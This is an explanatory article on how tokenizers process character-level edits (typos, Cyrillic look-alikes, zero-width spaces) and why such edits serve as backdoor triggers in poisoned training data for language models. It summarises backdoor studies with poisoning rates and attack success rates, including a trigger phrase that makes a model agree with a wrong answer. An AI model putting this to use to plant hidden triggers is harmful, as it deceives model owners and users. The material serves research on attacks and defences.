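# How Subword Tokenization Turns Character-Level Changes into Backdoor Triggers

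## Characters, tokens and backdoor triggers

Before a language model processes text, a separate component called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. Most current models use subword tokenization, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into smaller pieces. This splitting matters for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker who can alter part of a model's training data plants a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style, or something as small as a typo, a letter from another alphabet or a character that takes up no space on the screen.

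### From the screen to the embedding

*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "ideas", in a line from a film review, to demonstrate several triggers. A reader sees the word as five glyphs, the shapes that a font draws. The computer stores characters, and Unicode, the international standard for text, identifies each character by a number called its code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. The letter "e" is U+0065, and the whole word is the sequence U+0069, U+0064, U+0065, U+0061, U+0073.

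Under the rules in *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, letters from different scripts are distinct characters even when they look the same. The Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е" therefore have different code points, U+0065 and U+0435, although most fonts draw them alike. As a result, two strings can look identical on screen but differ in memory. The Unicode Consortium treats this as a security problem, which Davis and Suignard (2021), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, trace to the large number of characters and the variety of writing systems. The consortium also publishes lists of easily confused characters, which attackers can also use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, used one of these lists as a dictionary of substitutions. Its entry for "e" offers four look-alikes, including the Cyrillic letter.

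Code points are numbers that a computer must convert to bytes, units of eight bits, to store or send. The usual conversion is UTF-8, and *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) defines it as an internet standard. Code points up to U+007F, which cover unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte. Those up to U+07FF take two, those up to U+FFFF take three, and the rest take four. The Cyrillic "е" falls in the two-byte range, which uses the pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx. Its number, 435 in hexadecimal, is 10000110101 in binary. Those eleven digits replace the x's to give 11010000 10110101, or D0 B5 in hexadecimal. The Latin "e" is the single byte 65. Each code point has only one valid encoding, so the two letters always have different bytes.

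The tokenizer then turns the bytes into token numbers using a vocabulary, a fixed list of numbered tokens. The simplest tokenizer uses each byte's value as its token number, as in *Back to Bytes* (Moryossef, Meister and colleagues, 2025). With this tokenizer, "ideas" becomes 105, 100, 101, 97, 115, and the version with a Cyrillic "е" becomes 105, 100, 208, 181, 97, 115. A subword tokenizer has a much longer vocabulary, whose entries are strings of one or more bytes. A common word like "ideas" may well be a single entry, but the altered word usually is not, so the tokenizer splits it into several tokens.

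With many tokenizers, any character-level edit must change the tokens. This follows from the condition in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) that decoding the tokens of any text returns exactly that text. If two different byte strings produced the same tokens, decoding those tokens would have to return both strings, which is impossible. The guarantee doesn't hold for systems that clean up the characters before tokenizing, or for older tokenizers that replace anything they cannot represent with a single unknown token. The unknown token doesn't show which odd character was there, but it still makes the altered word different from the clean one.

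In the last step, each token number selects one row of a table. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) describes a table with one row per vocabulary entry and as many columns as the model's vectors have dimensions. Each row is a token's embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts, and all later computation starts from these vectors. The token number only identifies the row, and nothing in the lookup connects the row for a Latin "e" with the rows for its Cyrillic lookalike. Their vectors become similar only if training pushes them together, and there is little reason to expect that for letters that rarely occur in the same contexts.

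### Three small edits

The same word can carry each of the three kinds of edit that matter here.

| Version | On screen | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ideas | U+0069 U+0064 U+0065 U+0061 U+0073 | 69 64 65 61 73 |
| Typo | ideal | U+0069 U+0064 U+0065 U+0061 U+006C | 69 64 65 61 6C |
| Look-alike letter | idеas | U+0069 U+0064 U+0435 U+0061 U+0073 | 69 64 D0 B5 61 73 |
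| Invisible character | ideas | U+0069 U+0064 U+0065 U+200B U+0061 U+0073 | 69 64 65 E2 80 8B 61 73 |

The crudest trigger is a typo. Chen and colleagues picked a word at the start, middle or end of a text and randomly inserted, deleted or replaced letters, with at most three edits per word. In their example, changing "ideas" to "ideal" at the end of a lukewarm review made a backdoored classifier rate it strongly positive, with 99.99% confidence. A careful reader can spot the misspelling, and an edit can change the meaning of a sentence, as when "not" becomes "knot". Another weakness is that "ideal" is an ordinary English word, so clean reviews contain it too.

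A trigger can use a homoglyph, a look-alike letter from another script. The reader sees the intended word, and ordinary English text almost never contains a Cyrillic letter in the middle of "ideas". Attackers can also replace every letter of a short word. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) gives the example of "Hi" written with two Cyrillic letters, U+041D and U+0456. In that attack, the trigger only carries a malicious embedding that the attacker optimizes directly, and a single token with one altered vector could be enough.

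Invisible characters go between letters and leave the letters unchanged. The table's example is the zero-width space, U+200B, which has a code point and three bytes but no visible shape. Chen and colleagues had 24 zero-width characters to choose from, along with 31 control characters such as the one that once rang a terminal's bell. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bad Characters* that invisibility depends partly on the font, since a font designer could choose to draw these characters, though the common fonts do not.

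Such edits would work only in the laboratory if real software stripped out unusual characters. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested this for text messages. They sent ten messages per type of edit from one Android phone to another and to an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact and looked the same on both phones. Control characters that reverse the display order of text did not survive, because the messaging app corrupted them while the sender was still composing. The sample is small and covers one channel, but it shows that homoglyphs and invisible characters can pass through everyday software. A plain typo contains no unusual characters to strip.

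### Backdoors and how to measure them

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a worked example in which a small model learns to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should answer Lima. The attacker takes a fraction of the training examples, puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of each, and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima to ordinary users, but it agrees with the user that the capital is Quito when the prompt begins with the phrase.

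The phrase is the trigger, and each training example altered to include it and a new target is a poisoned example. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker wanted. It is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model handles correctly. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 88% in the Peru example. Someone who tests the model without knowing the phrase has almost no chance of finding it.

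Researchers measure normal behavior in different ways, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Chen and colleagues count how often the backdoored model agrees with a model trained only on clean data, whether or not either is right. Li and colleagues use each task's own standard measure.

The idea predates modern language models: *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to work by Geigel in 2013, which hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights. It also works at a much larger scale than the Peru example. *Gaperon* (2025) introduces a family of English-French language models with harmless trigger sequences deliberately placed in their pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. These triggers make the model switch languages. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines one of them, a nine-token Latin sequence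 that turns English output into French. The smallest Gaperon model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched in over 89% of cases for both triggers tested, and the versions with 8 and 24 billion parameters switched in over 98%.

### Backdoors and adversarial inputs

Homoglyphs and invisible characters are also used in adversarial inputs, and evidence about these attacks is easily mistaken for evidence about backdoors. An adversarial input exploits a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker sends altered text to the finished model and looks for a version that makes it fail. Boucher and colleagues did this to five open-source models and three commercial ones, from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their program tried invisible edits, kept those that damaged the output most, and refined them over several rounds, which took about seven minutes per sentence in the translation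 experiments. A single edit could noticeably degrade a vulnerable model, and three were enough to break most of them. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a similar attack on commercial text services using zero-width characters. It also mentions that in 2018 criminals hid such characters in web addresses to get phishing emails past Microsoft's filters.

A backdoor attacker acts earlier, by influencing the training data. Gaining even some influence is difficult, but it lets the attacker choose a trigger first and let training make it effective, rather than search each sentence for a weak spot. Li and colleagues note that any word can become the trigger, whereas an adversarial attacker has to find the words that matter to the model's decision.

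The results on adversarial inputs are good evidence that models process a word differently when it contains a Cyrillic letter or a zero-width space. The delivery test of Salman and colleagues applies to both adversarial and backdoor attacks, since it concerns only whether the characters reach the model. But an edit that disrupts a model does not necessarily make it produce one chosen output reliably. For that, the model has to learn a rule from the poisoned examples.

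### The training objective

Li and colleagues write the goal of a backdoor attack as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the target. In the notation of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), with *g*(*x*, *t*) for an input *x* to which the attacker has applied the trigger *t*, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\,\in\,D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\ y_i\big)\ +\ \sum_{(g(x_j,t),\,y_j^{*})\,\in\,D_{\text{poison}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(g(x_j,t)),\ y_j^{*}\big)$$

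Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *f*<sub>θ</sub> for the model and ℓ for the loss on one example. The first sum runs over the clean examples with their correct answers, and minimizing it preserves normal behavior. The second sum runs over the poisoned examples, each paired with the attacker's target *y*\*. In the data-poisoning setting, the victim, not the attacker, carries out this minimization by training in the ordinary way on a dataset that contains both kinds of example.

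A backdoor attack can work with very few poisoned examples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to detect toxic comments, using roughly 29,000 training texts. They replaced the first three characters of some toxic comments with homoglyphs and relabeled those comments as harmless. With only 87 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the attack success rate was 97.91%. The model's score for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones was 95.25%, compared with 94.80% for a model without the backdoor, so normal performance did not suffer. In another series, at a poisoning rate of 3%, replacing a single character at the front of the text gave an attack success rate of 83.70%, and replacing four gave 99.45%.

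The formula implies a condition for the attack to work, though it doesn't explain why so few examples are enough. The model can keep both sums low only if triggered and clean inputs still differ when they reach it, and the difference must be one that clean data seldom contains. Otherwise, minimizing the first sum trains the model to ignore the pattern. For example, if the system converted every Cyrillic look-alike back to its Latin original before tokenizing, the 87 poisoned comments would reach the model as ordinary toxic comments with the wrong label. They would be a little noise among thousands of correctly labeled comments, and the easiest way to reduce the total loss would be to ignore them.

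A misspelling or a Cyrillic letter evidently meets that condition often enough. Such an edit is a clear signal to the model, which learns it from a few dozen examples, even though a person barely notices the edit or cannot see it at all. The reason depends largely on what the tokenizer does with the altered word.

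## How a tokenizer splits an altered word

A subword tokenizer splits a misspelled word such as "newset" by the same procedure it uses for "newest". *LLBPE* (2026) lists three dominant methods: the unigram tokenizer, WordPiece, and byte-pair encoding (BPE), which most current language models use. These methods choose differently among the possible splits, so the same typo can become different token sequences in two models.

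### Byte-pair encoding

BPE began as a data-compression method, which Gage published in 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words it had never met. Training a BPE tokenizer requires a body of text and a chosen number of merges:

1. List every distinct word with its count, and write each word as a sequence of single characters. These characters are the first vocabulary entries.
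2. Count how often each pair of neighboring symbols occurs, weighting every word by its count.
3. Join the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and add that symbol to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of merges is complete.

The result is an ordered list of merges. The vocabulary has one entry for each starting character and one for each merge. The procedure never counts pairs that span two words.

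Sennrich and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. This version omits the mark they add to the end of each word. At the start, the most frequent pairs are e+s and s+t, which each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair w+e occurs eight times, and l+o and o+w occur seven times each. If the algorithm merges e+s first, the count of w+e drops from eight to two, because the second "e" of "newest" now belongs to the new symbol "es". The first seven merges are as follows, with spaces separating the symbols.

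| Merge | New token | Count | Tied with | "newest" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | es | 9 | s+t | n e w es t |
| 2 | est | 9 | none | n e w est |
| 3 | lo | 7 | o+w | n e w est |
| 4 | low | 7 | none | n e w est |
| 5 | ne | 6 | e+w, w+est | ne w est |
| 6 | new | 6 | w+est | new est |
| 7 | newest | 6 | none | newest |

The corpus contains ten different letters, so the vocabulary now has 17 entries.

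To encode a new string, the tokenizer replays these merges. As Berglund and van der Merwe define it in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023), the tokenizer starts from single characters, finds the earliest-learned merge that fits anywhere, applies it at the leftmost place, and repeats until no merge fits. The widely used libraries SentencePiece and HuggingFace differ slightly in how they repeat a merge, but Berglund and van der Merwe prove that the results are identical whenever each merge builds only on earlier ones, as it always does after training.

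The merges in the table turn "newest" into one token. In the typo "newset", the first two merges do not apply because they require an "e" directly before an "s", and the typo reverses those letters. Merges 3 and 4, which build "low", do not apply either. Merges 5 and 6 build "new", but merge 7 cannot join it to "est", which never formed. The result is four tokens, new|s|e|t.

Other edits to the same word break it in other ways:

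| String | Change | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| newest | none | newest |
| newset | two letters swapped | new s e t |
| newst | one letter missing | new s t |
| newesst | one letter doubled | new es s t |
| nwest | one letter missing near the start | n w est |
| lowest | a real word, absent from the corpus | low est |

The last row shows why Sennrich and colleagues wanted the method. "Lowest" never occurred in training, yet the tokenizer splits it into two sensible pieces whose meanings a model can combine. Because the method can split unseen words, a typo also always gets a valid split, whether or not the pieces make sense. Fragments alone are therefore not a sign of tampering. Berglund and van der Merwe show that GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 entries, splits even correctly spelled words, such as "aboard" into ab|oard and "vessel" into ves|sel.

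### The unigram tokenizer

BPE always follows its merge order, even when a better split is available. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed a tokenizer that scores the possible splits and keeps the best. Every token *x* in the vocabulary has a probability *p*(*x*), and the model assumes that tokens occur independently. The probability of a split into tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>M</sub> is then the product of their probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

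$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_M)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(x_i)$$

Kudo's method builds its vocabulary by pruning a large initial list, whereas BPE starts with a small one and adds to it. The initial list contains all the characters and the most frequent longer strings. An iterative procedure called expectation-maximization estimates the token probabilities that best explain the training text. The trainer then calculates how much worse the fit would be without each token and discards the least useful ones (a fifth of the list, for example), but always keeps single characters. It repeats this process until the vocabulary reaches its target size.

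The two methods can split a string differently even with the same vocabulary, as with "ness". Suppose the unigram tokenizer has the 17 entries from the BPE example, with *p*(n) = 0.01, *p*(ne) = 0.02, *p*(es) = 0.005 and *p*(s) = 0.02. Only three splits of "ness" are possible.

| Split | Probability | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| ne s s | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008 | −11.74 |
| n es s | 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.000001 | −13.82 |
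| n e s s | 0.01 × *p*(e) × 0.02 × 0.02 | below −12.43 |

The unigram tokenizer produces ne|s|s. The third split cannot be the most probable for any value of *p*(e), since multiplying by a probability below 1 lowers the product. BPE produces n|es|s, which is one-eighth as likely under the unigram model. BPE learned the merge for "es" before the merge for "ne", so it applies the "es" merge first, and the "e" can then no longer merge with the "n".

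Listing every split works for four letters but not for long strings, because the number of splits can double with each added character. The tokenizer uses the Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming that stores only the best score for each prefix:

- For "n", the only option scores −4.61.
- For "ne", the single token "ne" scores −3.91. Adding "e" to the best split of "n" can only give less than −4.61, so the algorithm keeps "ne".
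- For "nes", adding "s" to the best split of "ne" gives −7.82, and adding "es" to the best split of "n" gives −9.90. It keeps the first.
- For "ness", the last token must be "s", which gives −11.74.

Reading the stored choices backward recovers s, s and ne. At each position the algorithm only has to look back by the length of the longest token, so its running time grows linearly with the length of the text.

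A language model's input does not show that two splits spell the same string. Kudo gives five ways of dividing "Hello World" using one vocabulary. One begins with token number 13586 and another with 320, and a translation model treats the splits as completely different inputs. An attacker who designs a typo around one tokenizer therefore cannot count on a model with a different tokenizer to split it into the same pieces.

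### WordPiece

BERT, the model in Li and colleagues' toxic-comment backdoor, uses WordPiece, which has the simplest encoding rule of the three. Starting from the left, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the text, then does the same with what remains. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) calls this rule MaxMatch. Encoding uses no merge order or probabilities. With the vocabulary above, "newset" becomes new|s|e|t and "ness" becomes ne|s|s. In practice, WordPiece marks pieces that continue a word with the prefix "##", so an "s" inside a word is a different token from an "s" that begins one.

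Greedy matching cannot revise its choices. If the vocabulary also contained "news", the typo "newset" would begin with that token, leaving only "et" to divide. The model would then receive a misspelling of "newest" as a word related to news. Under the formal definition in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020), if nothing matches at some point, the whole word becomes the unknown token, even if its earlier pieces matched.

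### Where the disturbance stops

Nearly all of these tokenizers first cut the text into chunks, usually words, in a step called pre-tokenization, and then process each chunk separately. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, states that in the two main methods, neither a BPE merge nor a candidate token in a unigram split can cross a chunk boundary. The tokens of a chunk therefore depend only on the characters in that chunk. If a typo changes "newest" and leaves the boundaries in place, every other word in the sentence keeps the same tokens, although the model reads those words in a changed context.

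The boundaries usually come from a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings belong together. According to *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), the software finds the longest stretch from the start of the text that fits the pattern, removes it as a chunk and repeats this on the rest. The space between two words normally goes with the second word, so changing the last letter of the first does not affect how the second is split. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4o's pattern, which splits text into runs of letters, groups of one to three digits, runs of punctuation and stretches of whitespace. GPT-2's older pattern is similar but does not limit the number of digits in a run.

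Some edits change where a word is split into chunks. The splitting patterns rely on the categories that Unicode assigns to characters, such as letter, number and punctuation, which *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) lists. A Cyrillic "е" is a letter, so a word that contains one stays in a single chunk, although merges that expect the Latin "e" no longer apply. A zero-width space is neither a letter nor a digit, so inserting one in "ideas" puts "ide" and "as" in different chunks, which no merge can rejoin, unless the software strips it out first. A capital letter can also split a word. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) notes that GPT-4o's pattern breaks before an uppercase letter that follows a lowercase one, so "newEst" becomes two chunks.

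Deleting a space does affect the neighboring word, because it merges two chunks into one. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the Turkish example "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Without the space, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into gü|ns|ay|ısı, where the token "ns" joins the last letter of the first word to the first letter of the second.

Some text has few boundaries. Berglund and van der Merwe point to Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, and to program code with the spaces removed. A few newer tokenizers, such as the one in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, cross word boundaries by design. In such cases a change can spread further. One of Berglund and van der Merwe's results implies that the spread ends as soon as the old and new versions share a token at the same place after the edit, since all later tokens are then identical.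 They also show that with some merge lists the two versions never share such a token. With the merges c+ab, ab+c and a+b, in that order, the string "abcabcabc" becomes abc|abc|abc, but adding a "c" at the front gives cab|cab|cab|c, which changes every token. Training could not produce this list, because its first merge uses "ab" before any merge has created it. They expect long chains of changes to be rare in practice but had not yet tested this.

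### How much character noise changes the tokens

Tao, Friedland and Kong measured these effects on real tokenizers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026). They corrupted English text in several ways, including replacing random characters and deleting random words, at rates from zero to 50%. To compare the token sequences before and after, they counted the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other, then divided by the length of the clean sequence. By that count, the change from "newest" to new|s|e|t takes four steps, one replacement and three insertions. The table gives their results for noise applied to 10% of characters or 10% of words.

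| Tokenizer | Word deletion | Character noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

Tao and colleagues found that character noise changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word deletion at this rate, and that the ratio fell toward 4 at higher rates.

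The factor compares equal rates of corruption, not single edits. A five-letter word has a 41% chance of being altered when each letter changes with probability 10%, whereas deletion at the same rate affects only 10% of words. Much of the gap therefore comes from character noise reaching more words. Tao and colleagues report that altering one character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, so a typical character edit does more than swap one token for another. Deleting one word changes 1.0 to 1.7 tokens. The difference per edit is smaller, between 1.6 and 3.7 times, but it is the relevant one for an attacker who alters a single word.

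The same noise also affected the models' outputs. Tao and colleagues tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors, four comparison models, and 18 text-generating models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. When rating how similar two sentences are, the sentence models kept 87–89% of their normal score under word deletion at a 10% rate, but only 51–63% under character noise at the same rate. For the text-generating models, the researchers compared the predicted probabilities for the next token with and without noise, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two predictions match and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. In the part of the study that tried training as a remedy, the divergence averaged 0.17 for word deletion and 0.30 for character noise.

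Three further results tie the effect to the tokenizer:

- Models responded to character noise in very different ways, but models with the same tokenizer were much more alike. The variation between sentence models was 14.2% overall, 5.6% among those with MiniLM's tokenizer and 8.6% among those with BERT's.
- Tao and colleagues gave the same training to CANINE, a model that reads single characters, and to three subword models. At a 10% rate of character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its normal score and the subword models averaged 53%. Under word deletion all four did about equally well.
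- Noise in blocks of 12 neighboring characters did about half as much damage to the token sequence as the same amount of noise in scattered single characters (0.36 against 0.73 changes per token). Blocks touch fewer words.

The number of changed tokens only partly explains how far noise shifts a sentence's vector. When the two kinds of noise changed the same number of tokens, deleting a word still shifted the vector about three times as much as respelling one, presumably because deletion removes meaning. The study is limited as evidence about backdoors because it covers only English and open models, none of which had poisoned training data. Its noise is also random and heavy, whereas a trigger is one deliberate edit that recurs. Further training on noisy text reduced the divergence for character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, so a model can learn to be less affected by misspellings.

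### Which vocabularies fragment text most

The models in that study differed in much more than their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues removed most of the other differences by training 14 language models of about a billion parameters each. All 14 had the same architecture, starting values and mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Each used a different existing tokenizer, ranging from ByT5's, which reads raw bytes and has a vocabulary of 259, to ones with around 256,000 entries.

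Altıntaş and colleagues counted tokens per word in 10,000 parallel text samples across the five languages. ByT5 fragments words most, averaging 5.79 tokens per word, with 4.40 in English and 7.72 in Farsi, where each letter takes two bytes. They also report heavy fragmentation, particularly outside English, for TokenMonster and Phi-3, whose vocabularies have about 32,000 entries. The multilingual version of BERT, with 110,000 entries, fragments words least, averaging 1.54 tokens per word and splitting only about one English word in ten. Its average may be low partly because it replaces some whole words with a single unknown token, as it does with the Turkish word "ineğin". The differences are small in English, where every tokenizer except ByT5 averages between 1.14 and 1.75 tokens per word.

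A larger vocabulary does not always encode text in fewer tokens. The tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 each have more than 150,000 entries, but on some measures they do no better than multilingual BERT's. Some of the entries are variants of the same word, such as Gemma 2's separate tokens for "hello" with and without a capital letter.

These counts describe clean text and do not show how much a typo will change the tokens. A tokenizer that keeps "newest" whole can even be affected more than one that splits it, because the typo replaces its single token with several. In ByT5, which represents every word as bytes, swapping two letters changes two of the six bytes and leaves the length the same. Altıntaş and colleagues tested the models on about 5,000 versions of simple questions such as "The capital of France is", with changes that real users might make, and found no significant correlation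 between these measures and how well a model performed. TokenMonster, whose vocabulary comes entirely from English, lost the least accuracy on average, 17%, compared with 24% across all models. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this is because it tends to give the same word the same tokens in different settings, for example with and without a space in front.

The models lost 11% of their accuracy on average when English questions contained look-alike letters, with losses ranging from 3% for Phi-3 to 28% for Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. The tests used few base questions, 40 in the multilingual part, so small differences between models mean little. The losses are also weak evidence about triggers, since a model can answer correctly despite a Cyrillic letter and still represent the word differently internally.

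Larger models also have this problem. Altıntaş and colleagues trained versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters using the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, and the average loss was 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively. In the study by Tao and colleagues, character noise shifted the predictions of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models more than those of any smaller model.

### Common pieces in an unusual order

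Most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues tested split the old spelling "capitall" into capit|all. Both tokens are ordinary, since "capit" is a normal start to a word and "all" is one of the most frequent words in English, but a model will rarely have seen "capit" followed by "all".

When an edit breaks a word, the tokenizer typically falls back on short, widely used entries because of how its vocabulary is built. BPE adds a token only when its two parts form the most frequent pair at that step. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024) point out in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* that this in effect sets a minimum number of occurrences for every entry. Short entries also appear in many words. For example, "est" occurs in "widest" and "lowest", and single letters occur in initials, abbreviations and unfamiliar names.

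The four-word corpus is too small to show that a typo usually splits a word into familiar tokens. After the seven merges, the corpus is tokenized as low, low|e|r, newest and w|i|d|est. The tokens "new", "s" and "t" are in the vocabulary but no longer occur on their own, so a model trained on this corpus would have had no training on three of the four tokens in new|s|e|t. In ordinary English text, "new" is a word in its own right. Even with a real vocabulary, though, a typo can occasionally produce a token on which the model has had little or no training. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which BPE created on the way to "safeguard" and which never occurred outside that word in their training text. They did not encounter it in testing, but a typo in the last letter, such as "safeguart", would produce it.

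The unusual order also follows from the training procedure. If "new" had often come directly before "s" within words, BPE would have merged them, so the pairs that remain separate inside a word are mostly those that seldom occur together. Rajaraman and colleagues use this property to analyze a simplified BPE, which looks at one portion of the training text at a time and adds a token only if some pair occurs often enough there. If it adds no token, no pair in that portion is frequent. Their proof concerns artificial data from a simple random process, but the reasoning also applies to pairs within words. It does not apply to pairs that span neighboring words, because merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. For example, the tokens for "of" and "the" stay separate even though they very often appear side by side.

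A rough calculation shows how rare such a sequence could be. Suppose each of its four tokens makes up one in every thousand tokens, a high frequency for a vocabulary of 100,000 entries. If tokens occurred independently, that exact sequence would appear about once in a trillion tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens, so the expected number of appearances would be 0.1. Tokens in real text are not independent, and typing habits make some errors much more likely than others, so a plausible typo will appear more often than this.

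Frequent misspellings are an exception. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer trained on web text, where "teh" is common, is more likely to have a token for it than one trained on carefully edited text. A typo can also produce another real word, as when "ideas" became "ideal". Changing "week" to "weak" swaps one ordinary token for another, and it made 6 of their 14 models miss the question about the number of days in a week. An attacker looking for a distinctive token sequence would need an error that people seldom make and that doesn't spell another word.

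## What happens to characters the vocabulary lacks

A typo such as "newset" rearranges letters that every English vocabulary contains, but a Cyrillic "е" or a zero-width space may have no entry, and then no merge or longest match can cover it. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a tokenizer can handle text it cannot represent: fail, drop the part it cannot represent, or replace that part with something else. Three designs are common in language models. WordPiece substitutes a placeholder, a tokenizer with byte fallback spells out the missing character as bytes, and byte-level BPE builds its whole vocabulary from bytes, so it can encode every character.

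### A placeholder for the whole word

Google (2018) published BERT's tokenizer as a short program, and its WordPiece loop shows how one letter can cost a whole word. Suppose the vocabulary has the 17 entries from the BPE example, and the first "e" of "newest" is Cyrillic:

1. The loop tries the whole word, then removes one letter at a time from the end until "n" matches.
2. It starts again at the Cyrillic "е" and tries the five strings that begin there, from "еwest" down to the single letter. None is in the vocabulary.
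3. It discards the "n" it had already found and outputs the unknown token, which BERT's vocabulary lists as [UNK].

The loop stops before it reaches "west", which it could have split into w|est. A zero-width space after "new" has the same effect if it reaches the loop. The unknown token replaces the whole word, so an altered "newest" and an altered "lowest" become the same token. Google's code also uses this token for any word longer than 200 characters, so it doesn't always indicate tampering.

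A foreign letter does not always produce the unknown token. The English vocabulary contains some Chinese characters because English Wikipedia does, according to a comment in Google's code. Common Cyrillic letters can enter a vocabulary in the same way. If the vocabulary had an entry for the Cyrillic "е", WordPiece would split the altered word into n|е|w|est instead of replacing it with the unknown token.

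### Spelling out the bytes

A tokenizer with byte fallback has ordinary tokens, which are strings of complete characters like those in the BPE and unigram examples so far, and one token for each possible byte. There are 256 byte tokens, or 243 if the tokenizer omits the 13 values that never occur in valid UTF-8. Firestone and colleagues note that byte fallback is the only remedy for missing characters that the SentencePiece library offers.

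With the merges from the four-word corpus, a BPE tokenizer with byte fallback encodes the altered "newest" as follows:

1. It writes the word as single characters: n, е, w, e, s, t.
2. It finds no entry for the Cyrillic "е" and substitutes the tokens for its two bytes, D0 and B5.
3. It replays the merges. The Latin letters at the end join into "es" and then "est". The merges for "ne" and "new" need a Latin "e" after the "n", so they do not apply.

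The result is n|D0|B5|w|est, five tokens in place of one. A zero-width space after "new" gives new|E2|80|8B|est, also five tokens.

Merges never join a fallback byte to its neighbors, because the trainer learns merges by counting pairs of characters and adds the byte tokens separately. For this reason, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* compares a byte-encoded character to a chunk boundary. A unigram tokenizer also separates the missing character from its neighbors, because no ordinary token contains it. Every possible split has to break on both sides of the character, so the tokenizer divides the text before and after it independently.

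Whether a character needs the fallback depends on how common it was in the text that trained the tokenizer. Firestone and colleagues show how the Gemma 3 tokenizer splits an Old Church Slavonic word meaning "many-eyed", which contains the "multiocular o", a letter found in a single fifteenth-century manuscript. The tokenizer encodes that letter as three byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE, and the remaining Cyrillic letters as five ordinary tokens, two of which hold several letters. A Cyrillic "е" inside "newest" would almost certainly be an ordinary token for Gemma 3, and one that is common in the Russian text the model was trained on. Only its position between Latin letters would be unusual.

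### Starting from bytes

Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 uses, needs no separate fallback because its starting vocabulary contains all 256 byte values. It learns merges over bytes as ordinary BPE does over characters. To encode a word, it converts the text to UTF-8, treats each byte as a token, and applies the merges within each chunk in the order it learned them. English letters take one byte each, so the merges from the four-word corpus would be unchanged, and the altered "newest" would again be split into n|D0|B5|w|est.

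Other scripts in the training text change which bytes the tokenizer merges. The letter "е" (bytes D0 B5) is one of the most frequent in Russian, so the trainer merges its two bytes into one token when the corpus contains much Russian text. The zero-width space (E2 80 8B) shares its first two bytes with every other character from U+2000 to U+203F, a range that includes curly quotation marks and dashes, so E2+80 is a frequent pair even in a mostly English corpus. The third byte, 8B, may remain a separate token.

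In the table below, spaces separate the tokens and a hyphen joins bytes that share one token.

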